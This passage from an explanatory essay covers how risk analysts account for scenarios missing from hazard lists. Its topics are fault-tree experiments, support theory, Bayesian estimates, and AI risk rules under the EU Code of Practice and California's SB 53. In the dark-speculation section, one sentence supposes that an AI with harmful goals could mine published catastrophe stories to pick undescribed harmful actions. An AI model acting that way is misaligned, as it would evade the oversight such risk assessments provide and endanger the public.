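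Adding up numbers across categories takes more care. An analyst can check the total for Critch and Russell's six types against another partition of the same class, as with the pipe breaks. The total for Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources can't be checked this way, because the sources overlap and may also leave something out. Overlap raises the total and omission lowers it, so the two errors can cancel, and a plausible total would not show that the list was complete.

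A second taxonomy also adds less if it resembles the first. Yampolskiy's four causes resemble the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues, and Sienicki and Sienicki's four starting points are nearly the same. Their agreement is weak evidence that four is the right number, since the later researchers had read the earlier work. An analyst who already has a list sorted by cause would probably learn more from one sorted by what breaks or by who is accountable.

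## What a list leaves out and how to estimate it

Even an analyst who uses several taxonomies will miss some scenarios, and a list with no entry for this remainder in effect gives it a probability of zero. The analyst can add an "other" entry and estimate its probability, but experiments suggest that most people's estimates are much too low.

### The car that fails to start

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment, first published in 1978, that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). It used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was labelled "all other problems". The psychologists asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start, and to divide the delays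 among the branches.

Some people saw a tree with three of its six main branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities, which was why the tree included "all other problems".

People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". People who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

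| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people forgot the missing causes | "Other" as people estimated it | "Other" if people remembered the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

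The "forgot" column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that people ignored the missing causes completely and divided the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before. The first group of students came within about one percentage point of this result.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account fully for the missing causes, while the students made 4% of it with one tree and 14% with the other. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still gave "other" less than half the share it should have had.

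The groups should have agreed, because a cause is equally common whether or not the tree shows it. This is true even if the people who saw the full tree were wrong about batteries, so the experiment does not depend on knowing why cars really fail to start.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. This can undermine the check that compares the sum of a list with a separate estimate for the whole class, because an expert who has already studied an incomplete list may underestimate the class as well. The two figures will then agree even though both are too low. It is safer to ask about the class before showing anyone the list.

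Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also report in *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the original paper) that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but that people thought a cause was more important when its branch was split into two. Whoever draws the tree can therefore make a cause look more important by dividing it, or less important by leaving it under "other", without giving any new evidence.

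### Why people overlook the missing causes

People may give "other" too little because the missing causes don't come to mind. They may also find the categories ambiguous. For example, a person who sees no "mischief" branch might reasonably count a stolen battery under "battery", and then "other" should not receive the missing branch's whole share. People may also trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

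Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations separately. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and observed people thinking of causes and sorting causes into categories. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had clear expectations about what a credible tree looks like. Failure to think of causes was a broad problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers could not remove made the problem worse.

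The result about credibility implies that people were not simply trusting the list's designer, so analysts who write their own lists can make the same mistake. An analyst who forgot a cause when writing the list is unlikely to remember it a minute later when estimating "other".

One remedy is to have people think of more causes before they estimate. When Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment with managers in 1988, a remedy of this kind helped only partly. It can also backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to come up with more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to come up with fewer, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of many causes as a sign that few were left.

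People who knew little about the subject relied on how easily causes came to mind, while people who knew more relied on the causes themselves. Listing many causes is therefore more promising for specialists, because a longer list should remind them how much "other" contains. Members of the public might do better listing only two or three.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They think people start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Cutting the list from seven branches to four raises the equal share from 14% to 25%, so someone who only counted branches would multiply the share of "other" by 1.75. The first group of students multiplied it by 1.8, but the other students multiplied it by 2.9 and the mechanics by 3.6, so counting can't fully explain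 the results.

This explanation also fits the effect of dividing a branch. When one branch out of seven becomes two out of eight, its combined starting share rises from 14% to 25%. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about a subject, but that even top experts in decision analysis have it. An analyst can test for it by giving similar groups of experts lists of different lengths. If the share they assign to "other" depends mainly on the number of entries, it reflects the list's layout more than the experts' knowledge.

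### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

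P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the amounts of support. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an example. "Homicide" generally has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", which in turn has no more than the two parts have when people consider them one at a time. Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make possibilities they already knew about more noticeable. Psychologists call this unpacking.

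The "other" category is a description with nothing unpacked. If A is one of four possible causes, the support for "not A" is

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)),

where w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose all four causes have a support of 1 and w is 0.5. The support for "not A" is then 1.5, so people judge A to have a probability of 1 / 2.5, or 40%. They do the same for B, C and D, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

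Koehler and colleagues tested this on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. They described college students who were each majoring in one of four subjects (economics, political science, psychology or sociology) and named one course each had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately, and only seven of the 115 gave totals of 100% or less. Other researchers have found totals above 100% among physicians and options traders.

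The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four majors, than when it was French literature or physics, which fit none of them well. Koehler and colleagues explain this by making w depend on the evidence:

w = 1 − b × s(A),

where b is a positive constant. The stronger the evidence for A, the less people think about what "not A" includes. If b is 0.5 and all four causes have a support of 0.5, w is 0.75 and the probabilities total 123%. Doubling the support for every cause raises the total to 160%, even though the evidence favours none of them more than before.

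This suggests that research on the catastrophes named in a list can make the unlisted ones seem less likely. A detailed report on influenza gives people good reasons to worry about influenza, but it may also make them less likely to ask what else could cause a pandemic. The experiments were about college majors and crime stories, so it is uncertain whether the effect is as strong among professional risk analysts.

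An analyst can use unpacking to correct the underestimate, by asking about several kinds of omission in place of a single "other". Slovic and colleagues list ways in which experts have missed routes to disaster, and these work fairly well as prompts:

- People make mistakes in operating the system, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems.
- The parts affect each other in ways nobody considered. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.
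- Safety measures change behaviour. Dams and levees make people feel safe enough to build on a flood plain, so floods become rarer but do more damage.
- One event disables several safeguards. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their cables ran close together.
- Harm builds up slowly, like the effects of acid rain.

Unpacking omissions into five kinds and estimating each separately may also produce a total that is too high, for the same reason that the four majors added up to more than 100%. In some later experiments, however, unusual examples made people judge the whole category less likely. An analyst should therefore compare the total with an estimate for the whole class, preferably from experts who have not seen the list.

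### Estimating "other" with Bayes' theorem

Kaplan and Garrick proposed estimating the frequency of their "other" category the same way as that of any listed scenario. They started from the fact that no scenario in this category has happened yet, which is evidence the analyst always has. If one had happened, the analyst would have listed it separately.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this evidence is worth. Let φ be the yearly frequency of "other" events and E the evidence. Then

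p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E).

The prior p(φ) is what the analyst believed about the frequency before considering the record. The likelihood p(E | φ) is the chance of seeing that record if the frequency were φ. If the frequency is constant and T years pass without an event, the likelihood is e^(−φT). The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaplan and Garrick did not choose a prior or calculate a result. A standard choice for someone who knows very little is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√φ. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a distribution proportional to

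φ^(−1/2) × e^(−φT),

which has a mean of 0.5 / T. The estimate therefore falls in proportion to the length of the record:

| Years without an "other" event | Mean estimate per year | 95% sure the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 200 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row could describe a reactor industry with 20,000 reactor-years of operation. A rate of 1 in 40,000 a year may be low enough to ignore for one reactor, but across 400 reactors it means an average of one "other" event per century.

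The middle row roughly describes American reactors when Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. An "other" entry of 1 in 400 would have been fifty times the combined probability of everything on the list, so the event-tree and fault-tree analysis would have hardly affected the total.

Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the prior should include what Rasmussen's team knew about a plant's design and operation. An engineer who understands reactors may have good reason to think that an unlisted core melt is much rarer than 1 in 400. That is a fair answer, but the low figure then comes from the engineer's judgment about what is missing, not from the record. Such judgment can be wrong even when the person knows the subject well, as the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment did.

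The result also depends on choices that are hard to justify. A prior that treats all frequencies as equally likely gives a mean of 1 / T, twice the 0.5 / T from the Jeffreys prior. Dividing "other" into ten kinds and applying the Jeffreys prior to each gives a total of 5 / T, which raises the estimate after 20,000 reactor-years without an event from 1 in 40,000 a year to 1 in 4,000. This resembles the bias Fox and Clemen found in people, because each new category adds its own starting share.

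Another problem is that the count of "other" events is always zero, because the analyst adds each new kind of accident to the list after it happens. Suppose a technology has a completely new kind of accident every five years. After 20 years and four such accidents, the "other" category is still empty, and the formula gives 0.5 / 20, or 1 in 40 a year. A more useful estimate counts the accidents that were missing from the list when they happened, which gives 4.5 / 20, or more than 1 in 5 a year.

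Sometimes an analyst can avoid these difficulties by using the failure record of the whole class. Slovic and colleagues mention that about 1 in 300 dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, although engineers typically did not calculate failure probabilities for new dams. That figure includes failures from causes that nobody had listed. If the listed causes for a typical new dam add up to only 1 in 1,000, unlisted causes account for the difference, about 1 in 430. This method requires a fairly long record of failures, which hardly ever exists for catastrophes.

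### New and changing systems

The estimate of 1 in 8 a year for a four-year-old technology depends only on the length of the record and the prior, and with a record that short, mostly on the prior. Any four-year-old invention without an "other" event gets the same figure, whether it is a new kind of reactor or a new kind of bicycle, so the figure is not evidence that the technology is dangerous.

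More years of data may not help if the system changes. The likelihood e^(−φT) assumes the frequency is the same every year. If engineers replace the system with a more powerful one each year, the data from earlier years come from different systems. An analyst who decides that only the latest year is relevant has to use T = 1 and gets 1 in 2.

The estimate also depends on how much the systems are used. Suppose the number of systems doubles every year, from 1,000 to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Four years without an event are then 15,000 system-years, which gives a mean rate of 0.5 / 15,000 per system per year. With 16,000 systems in the fifth year, the expected number of events is 0.53, about four times the original 1 in 8. Both calculations use the same history, so the analyst has to decide whether the risk depends on time or on use.

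The estimate also covers only frequency. Every entry in Kaplan and Garrick's set needs a damage figure as well, and a record without "other" events contains no information about how bad one would be. This may be the bigger gap for a catastrophe list, because the record could be the same whether the unlisted scenarios are mostly minor accidents or include human extinction.

### Shackle's residual hypothesis

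The economist G. L. S. Shackle faced a similar problem from the late 1940s onward. A businessman who lists the possible results of an investment also needs an entry for everything he has not thought of, which Shackle called the residual hypothesis. Shackle argued that nobody can know what probability to give it. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, applies this argument to Kaplan and Garrick. On this view, adding the category does not solve the problem as long as the analyst must still assign it a probability.

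Derbyshire distinguishes two reasons a list can be incomplete. Some facts already exist but are hidden from the analyst, and a better search might find them. Other possibilities arise only later, often because of decisions people make now. Competitors respond to a new product in ways nobody could have listed beforehand, and banks find ways around a financial regulation, so the risk returns in a different form. Publishing a risk analysis can also create new possibilities, since people act on it.

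A longer search can't find possibilities that do not exist yet. When one emerges, the probabilities already assigned may have to change, because the total must stay at 100%. Suppose an analyst gives three named scenarios 50%, 30% and 15% and leaves 5% for everything not listed. A new scenario then emerges that the analyst judges to be about 20% likely. Only 5% can come from the unlisted share, so the other 15% has to come from the named scenarios, even if nothing about them has changed.

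Shackle's alternative was potential surprise, meaning how surprised a person would be if something happened. Degrees of surprise do not have to add up to a fixed total, so several incompatible outcomes can all be completely unsurprising, including "something not on this list". When a new scenario emerges, the analyst gives it its own degree of surprise and leaves the others unchanged.

Shackle's measure describes ignorance honestly and lets the analyst avoid assigning the residual whatever percentage is left over. But on this measure a group of scenarios is only as surprising as its least surprising member, so it cannot show that many unlikely scenarios are likely as a group. The 55 threats of Coburn and colleagues each had a probability of 1% a year and together produced an event about every two years, yet on Shackle's scale 55 equally surprising threats are no less surprising than one.

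A government dividing a budget between flood walls and vaccine factories also needs to compare the risks with the costs, and it cannot calculate an expected loss from degrees of surprise. Kaplan and Garrick drew the opposite conclusion from a shortage of data, writing that "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", by which they meant a degree of confidence.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of assigning a probability to "other". A rough probability is useful if it only has to make the analyst's confidence explicit so that people can challenge it, but Shackle's refusal to give one is safer if people will read it as a measurement. An analyst could report probabilities for the named scenarios, describe the remainder in words, and calculate how probable the remainder would have to be to change the decision, which doesn't require knowing its true probability.

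### Bounds on unexamined scenarios

Nuclear waste researchers have developed this idea of asking whether the omitted scenarios could change the decision. In *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019) define a set of scenarios as comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty is small enough for analysts to determine whether the system is safe. The set does not have to include every possible future, which would be impossible.

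As a simplified example, suppose an analyst has examined scenarios that account for 90% of the total probability, including 2% in which the repository leaks too much radioactivity. The risk is 2% if the repository leaks too much in none of the unexamined scenarios, and 12% if it does in all of them. If regulators allow 15%, the repository is safe whatever the unexamined scenarios contain. If they allow 1%, it is unsafe. If they allow 5%, the analyst has to examine more scenarios.

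Tosoni and colleagues tried a more elaborate version on a near-surface repository, to demonstrate the method rather than to make a real safety assessment. They built a Bayesian network of the factors that affect how much radiation reaches the public, and treated each combination of the factors' values as a scenario. Instead of single probabilities, they used ranges drawn partly from computer simulations and partly from experts. Where the experts disagreed, they allowed every possible weighted average of their views. An optimisation program then searched for the lowest and highest risk consistent with all the ranges.

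Tosoni and colleagues first estimated that the chance of exceeding the radiation threshold was between 0.03% and 99%. More simulations narrowed the interval to between 3.3% and 86%, but the team concluded that the scenarios might still not be comprehensive. A regulator could use the narrower interval to judge the repository only if the highest chance they allowed was below 3.3% or above 86%. For example, a regulator who allowed a 1% chance could reject the repository, but one who allowed 10% could not decide.

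A single estimate of, say, 20% would have hidden the uncertainty that this wide interval shows. The usual alternative is to calculate the dose in a handful of chosen scenarios and compare each with the limit. Tosoni and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how likely the scenarios that exceed the limit are, or whether the analyst needs more scenarios.

The bounds still depend on the network. They cover included combinations that the analysts did not simulate enough, but not factors missing from the network. If the network omits the possibility that people will one day drill into the site, no amount of simulation will widen the interval to allow for it.

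The experts' ranges may also be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the seven ranges included it. A weighted average of expert opinions can't go beyond the most extreme opinion, so if all the experts are wrong in the same direction, the average will be too.

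### How often hazard reviews miss hazards

The best way to estimate how much a list leaves out would be to take a few hundred accidents, find the hazard review each site had carried out beforehand, and count how many of the accidents were not in the reviews. Such measurements seem to be scarce, even in the chemical industry, which has long experience of both reviews and accidents.

Chemical companies often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team examines a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were too much flow or none. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and note that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, a case study from the oil and gas industry, also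 reports that accident investigations keep finding hazards that the reviews had not recognised. Neither source estimates the percentage of hazards that reviews miss.

The writer Jack Devanney makes the much stronger claim that almost all nuclear power accidents followed sequences missing from the risk models. His example is the fire at Browns Ferry, which started when a workman used a candle to check a foam seal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fire happened in March 1975, before the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study that October.

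The claim also shows why a miss rate is hard to define. A fault tree could easily contain "fire damages the control cables" but is unlikely to contain "a workman's candle sets fire to a foam seal". An investigator who requires an exact match will conclude that reviews miss nearly everything, while one who accepts an entry as broad as "fire" will conclude that they miss very little. A sensible test might be whether the entry would have led the plant to install the right protection. At Browns Ferry, an entry for a cable fire would have been enough if it had led someone to notice that all the emergency cooling systems could fail together.

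Without a measured rate, companies rely on experts to judge whether a list is complete. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains that experts probably base this judgment on complete and incomplete fault trees they have seen for similar systems, which taught them to recognise typical omissions. To learn this, they need a large enough sample of past cases and feedback on which lists turned out to be wrong. An expert on a common type of chemical plant may have both, but nobody has this experience with catastrophes that have never happened.

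Strigini also notes that an expert who doubts that a system will be extremely reliable deserves more trust than one who is sure it will be, because the doubter has probably seen such projects fail. The same should apply to lists, since an expert who thinks something is missing may be recognising a familiar gap, but would need to have seen many lists that really were complete to judge that nothing is missing.

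Analysts already know about some of the scenarios in the remainder. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a conference speech, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis, but he attributed much of the incompleteness to analysts' choices. He argued that they know how to include sabotage, accidents that affect several reactors at once, and the loss of roads and power around a plant, but often leave these out because regulations don't require them. He also wanted them to model how a plant recovers from an accident. Analysts can give each omission of this sort its own entry, which leaves less for the "other" category to cover.

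A second review can give a rough estimate of the rest. The oil and gas case study compares ordinary HAZOP reviews with a "cold eyes" review, in which people look at the plant afresh. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of all hazards. That makes the total about 60, and since the teams found 50 between them, about 10 are still missing.

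This calculation, which biologists also use to count fish in a lake, assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the real number is probably higher than 10. A second team from a different profession would give a better estimate and would probably find more of the missing hazards.

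## What an illustrative list can support in decisions and rules

Whether a partial list of hazards is good enough depends on the decision. An engineer who has a list of fifty hazards and suspects that ten more are missing can use the list to decide which valve to replace first, but not to prove that the plant is safe enough to run.

An illustrative list often works well for comparing safeguards. Suppose one safeguard would prevent an average of $30 million a year of damage from the listed scenarios, and another, at the same cost, would prevent $10 million. The unlisted scenarios can reverse this ranking only if the second safeguard prevents at least $20 million a year more damage from them than the first does. Someone who believes it does can describe the kind of scenario they mean, and the analyst can add it to the list.

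A few examples can also reveal a shared weak point. Avin and colleagues needed only eight catastrophes to see the value of producing food without sunlight. Adding a ninth might make another measure more attractive, but it wouldn't make that finding false.

An exercise needs just one scenario. In a 2024 RAND study, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found other ways to use a model. Exercises are better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out, and the RAND study tested models that are long out of date.

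### The listed total as a lower bound

Many rules set a limit on the total risk, and here a partial list runs into trouble. Let L be the expected yearly damage from the listed scenarios and U the expected yearly damage from all the others. Then

total = L + U ≥ L,

because U can't be negative. Suppose the limit is $100 million a year. If L is $130 million, the total is over the limit whatever U is. If L is $60 million, the total could be $61 million or $6 billion. A partial list can therefore show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

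L is a lower bound on the true total only if the estimates are right and the scenarios don't overlap. L may exceed the true total if an analyst assigns $60 million to scenarios that actually cost $20 million, or counts the same catastrophe twice.

The argument also fails when applied to the damage AI adds rather than total damage. AI helps defenders as well as attackers, so it can reduce the damage from an unlisted scenario, and two of SaferAI's nine estimates fell. If AI adds $50 million of damage from listed attacks and prevents $70 million from unlisted ones, total damage falls by $20 million.

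### What the 2026 workshop concluded

Jackson and colleagues based *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* partly on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Lower bounds are useful for identifying the main routes to harm and comparing interventions, but they are less suited to setting thresholds or assuring safety, which call for an upper bound or a worst case.

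Nobody has an objective criterion for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack techniques, and analysts studying loss of control over an AI have no past cases to start from. Lewis and colleagues' standard for reactors, under which an omission matters if it changes the total risk by a factor of two, could serve as a criterion, but an analyst would need to know roughly what was missing to apply it. Jackson and colleagues call more modestly for a way to tell whether a given estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

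The participants also doubted that more detailed models are worth building with the data now available. A detailed model needs more numbers, and if many of them are guesses, a small change in the assumptions can change the result a lot. For example, if an analyst multiplies eight estimates that are each too high by a factor of 1.5, the result is about 26 times too high. With three estimates that are each too high by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high. The participants saw more promise in combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right.

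They largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because a model built to show whether an AI system has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard works best. Models with different assumptions can also be used to check each other's results. If one estimates yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, but both rank the same safeguard first, a government can choose that safeguard without settling which figure is right.

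Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasters average several models and give more weight to the ones that predict better. But forecasters can check their models against the next day's weather, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can score models of catastrophes that haven't happened. Models built from the same list of scenarios also share its gaps, so their agreement isn't evidence that the list is complete.

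### A network of causes instead of separate scenarios

The workshop paper compares SaferAI's scenario method with a rival proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Contributors to each proposal helped write the comparison. The rival method replaces the list with a Bayesian network, in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. For each variable, the analyst fills in a table of its probabilities under every combination of states of the variables that point to it.

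Here is an invented table for the chance that a fraudulent email tricks an employee into giving away a password:

| | Employee has had training | Employee has had no training |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes convincing emails | 20% | 60% |
| AI writes unconvincing emails | 5% | 20% |

If there is a 50% chance that the email is convincing and an independent 50% chance that the employee has been trained, the email works about 26% of the time. Training everyone lowers this to 12.5%. If an email has worked, the analyst can also calculate a 76% chance that the employee had no training. In a larger network, the analyst can use the same calculations to find which advance in AI would do most to push the risk over a threshold, or which defence would reduce it most.

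The analyst can also use the network to combine expert opinion with data. If an expert estimates a success rate of 20% and is as confident as if they had seen ten attempts, the estimate counts as two successes in ten. If researchers then observe 12 successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35%.

Every combination of states in the network is a scenario, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a few in advance. The method can also require far fewer numbers than estimating each combination separately. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, but if no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it, the analyst needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities.

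The combinatorial explosion returns when a node has many causes. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so ten causes require 1,024. If each cause has five states, the number is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. No expert can supply that many, so the analyst has to merge causes, drop some, or reduce their states to yes and no. Each of these loses information. For instance, a node that records only whether an attack succeeded cannot represent an attacker stealing half the data.

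Standard networks can't contain loops either, which makes it hard to represent attackers who change tactics when defenders respond. A network also omits any variable nobody thought of, and the effect on the estimate is less predictable than with a list. Leaving out self-spreading worms would probably make the estimate too low, but leaving out defenders' own AI tools could make it too high, so an analyst can't assume that a network's result is a lower bound.

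According to the proposal, early networks will probably be small or medium-sized and answer fairly narrow questions. That seems realistic, and it means someone still has to choose which questions to leave out.

### European and Californian rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the obligations took effect, with the Commission's enforcement powers starting a year later.

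The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires developers who sign up to identify a model's systemic risks through a structured process, and also to consider a set of risks that the Code specifies. For each risk, they must write scenarios that are "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. They use these scenarios to model the risk and then estimate its probability and severity, though the estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or "critical". They then decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If not, they may not proceed with the model until they have made it acceptable.

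An illustrative list could satisfy the requirement for scenarios, but the decision about overall risk also depends on the unlisted ones. A strict regulator might say that the "appropriate" number of scenarios is however many that decision requires. The Code includes no test for whether the number is appropriate, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code also requires "state of the art" methods without defining them.

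The Code has other ways to catch a missing scenario. Developers must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, monitor models after release, and take account of serious incidents and near misses. They must update their reports when events undermine their reasons for accepting the risk, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The workshop participants similarly wanted updates when new evidence appears, as well as on a fixed schedule. These measures should shorten the time a scenario stays off the list, but they help less with a catastrophe that no near miss precedes.

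The Code also has developers define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. This can be stronger than any list, because if a model can't help anyone write working malware, no scenario that depends on such help can happen, including those nobody has imagined. But the argument doesn't cover scenarios that need only ordinary abilities, such as email fraud, and it no longer holds once the model gains the missing ability.

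Most of the safety frameworks that developers published up to 2025 relied on capability thresholds of this kind for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises them for using undefined terms such as "meaningful" and for generally omitting probabilities. Meta took a different approach and described three outcomes, each with one scenario:

- AI breaks into a well-protected company network without human help;
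- AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them;
- AI runs long scams from start to finish, causing widespread economic damage.

None of Meta's three outcomes is an attack on infrastructure such as a power grid, which several other developers included in their thresholds. Meta's scenarios are reasonable triggers for extra safeguards, since one dangerous scenario is enough to justify action. They would be a poor basis for concluding that the total risk from cyberattacks is low.

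Under the Code, developers send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. In it they describe how they identified the risks, the results of their modelling, why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. The reporting measures don't require developers to say whether their list of scenarios is complete or to estimate the risk from scenarios that aren't on it. But a developer who concludes that the overall risk is acceptable is still assuming that unlisted scenarios add little to it.

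California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophe numerically. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers of frontier models must define and assess thresholds for risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and publish their risk assessments and the protections tied to those thresholds. Like the European law, it largely lets developers choose how to assess the risks. Under this definition, one plausible scenario is enough to show that a catastrophic risk exists, but showing that there is none would require ruling out every scenario.

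### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose lengthening the list indefinitely. They model the proposal on a questionnaire from the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The program asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreading radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

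The proposal extends this to AI and adds probabilities. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. The first group then adds the result to a running total, publishes the story and the estimates, and starts another story. Carpenter and colleagues call this process dark speculation.

In their mathematical model, catastrophes are either observed, imagined but not yet observed, or unimagined, and each round moves one from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If a kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year and does average damage ξ, its expected yearly damage is λ × ξ. Analysts who don't speculate systematically may still think of it, with probability π. On average they therefore underestimate the yearly damage by

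(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

A catastrophe that happens once a century and does $5 billion of damage has an expected damage of $50 million a year. If analysts have a 20% chance of thinking of it, they leave out $40 million of that yearly figure on average.

Under the model, breadth is more useful than detail for finding missing risk. A story about a new kind of catastrophe adds that catastrophe's whole λ × ξ to the total. Extra detail in a story makes the underwriters' damage estimate less variable but doesn't change its average. Detail has other benefits, such as showing where someone could have intervened, but these are counted separately in the model.

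This result assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If added detail makes an event seem more likely to underwriters, as it did to Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, detailed stories will push the total up. Carpenter and colleagues hope that separating the writers from the underwriters will have the opposite effect, because a sceptical underwriter can assign a frightening story a very low frequency. Neither group will get much feedback, though, since the imagined losses never occur.

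It is also unclear what the underwriters should price. A radioactive car bomb at one corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on one Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so thousands of such stories would add very little to the total. If the underwriters price all radioactive car bombs, pricing a later story about Chicago would count the same risk twice. The writers would have to state which class of events each story represents and make sure the classes don't overlap.

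Carpenter and colleagues accept that speculation will never identify every possible catastrophe. Writers tend to write stories that resemble what they already know, and people who have imagined a great deal may become overconfident about what is left. For a single kind of catastrophe, further rounds of speculation may eventually not be worth the effort, but the whole process could go on forever if new kinds keep appearing. The running total always omits catastrophes no one has imagined, so it is a lower bound if the estimates are right.

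Attackers could learn from published stories, and an AI with harmful goals might use them to choose actions that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, even though this would make it harder for different groups to combine their work. The workshop participants suggested, as a compromise, that developers share general findings widely and give the details only to trusted technical bodies.

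### Safety margins

A regulator who can't wait for a complete list can require a safety margin. If the limit is $100 million a year, the rule might say that the listed scenarios must add up to no more than $20 million. The system then stays within the limit as long as the unlisted scenarios cause no more than $80 million. In general, if U is at most m times L, then

total ≤ (1 + m) × L,

and a developer can meet a limit T by keeping L at or below T / (1 + m).

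Using a margin is a sensible way to act on incomplete knowledge because it makes the assumption about missing scenarios explicit, so critics can dispute it. Comparing L directly with the limit amounts to assuming that nothing is missing. A margin also allows for estimates that are too low.

The Code requires a safety margin. The European Commission says that the margin must take account of limitations and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The examples include a model that becomes more capable after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. They don't include missing scenarios, though these would count as a limitation of an assessment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers sample wording for developers' frameworks that refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty",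 but a developer who copies the phrase still has to decide how large the margin should be.

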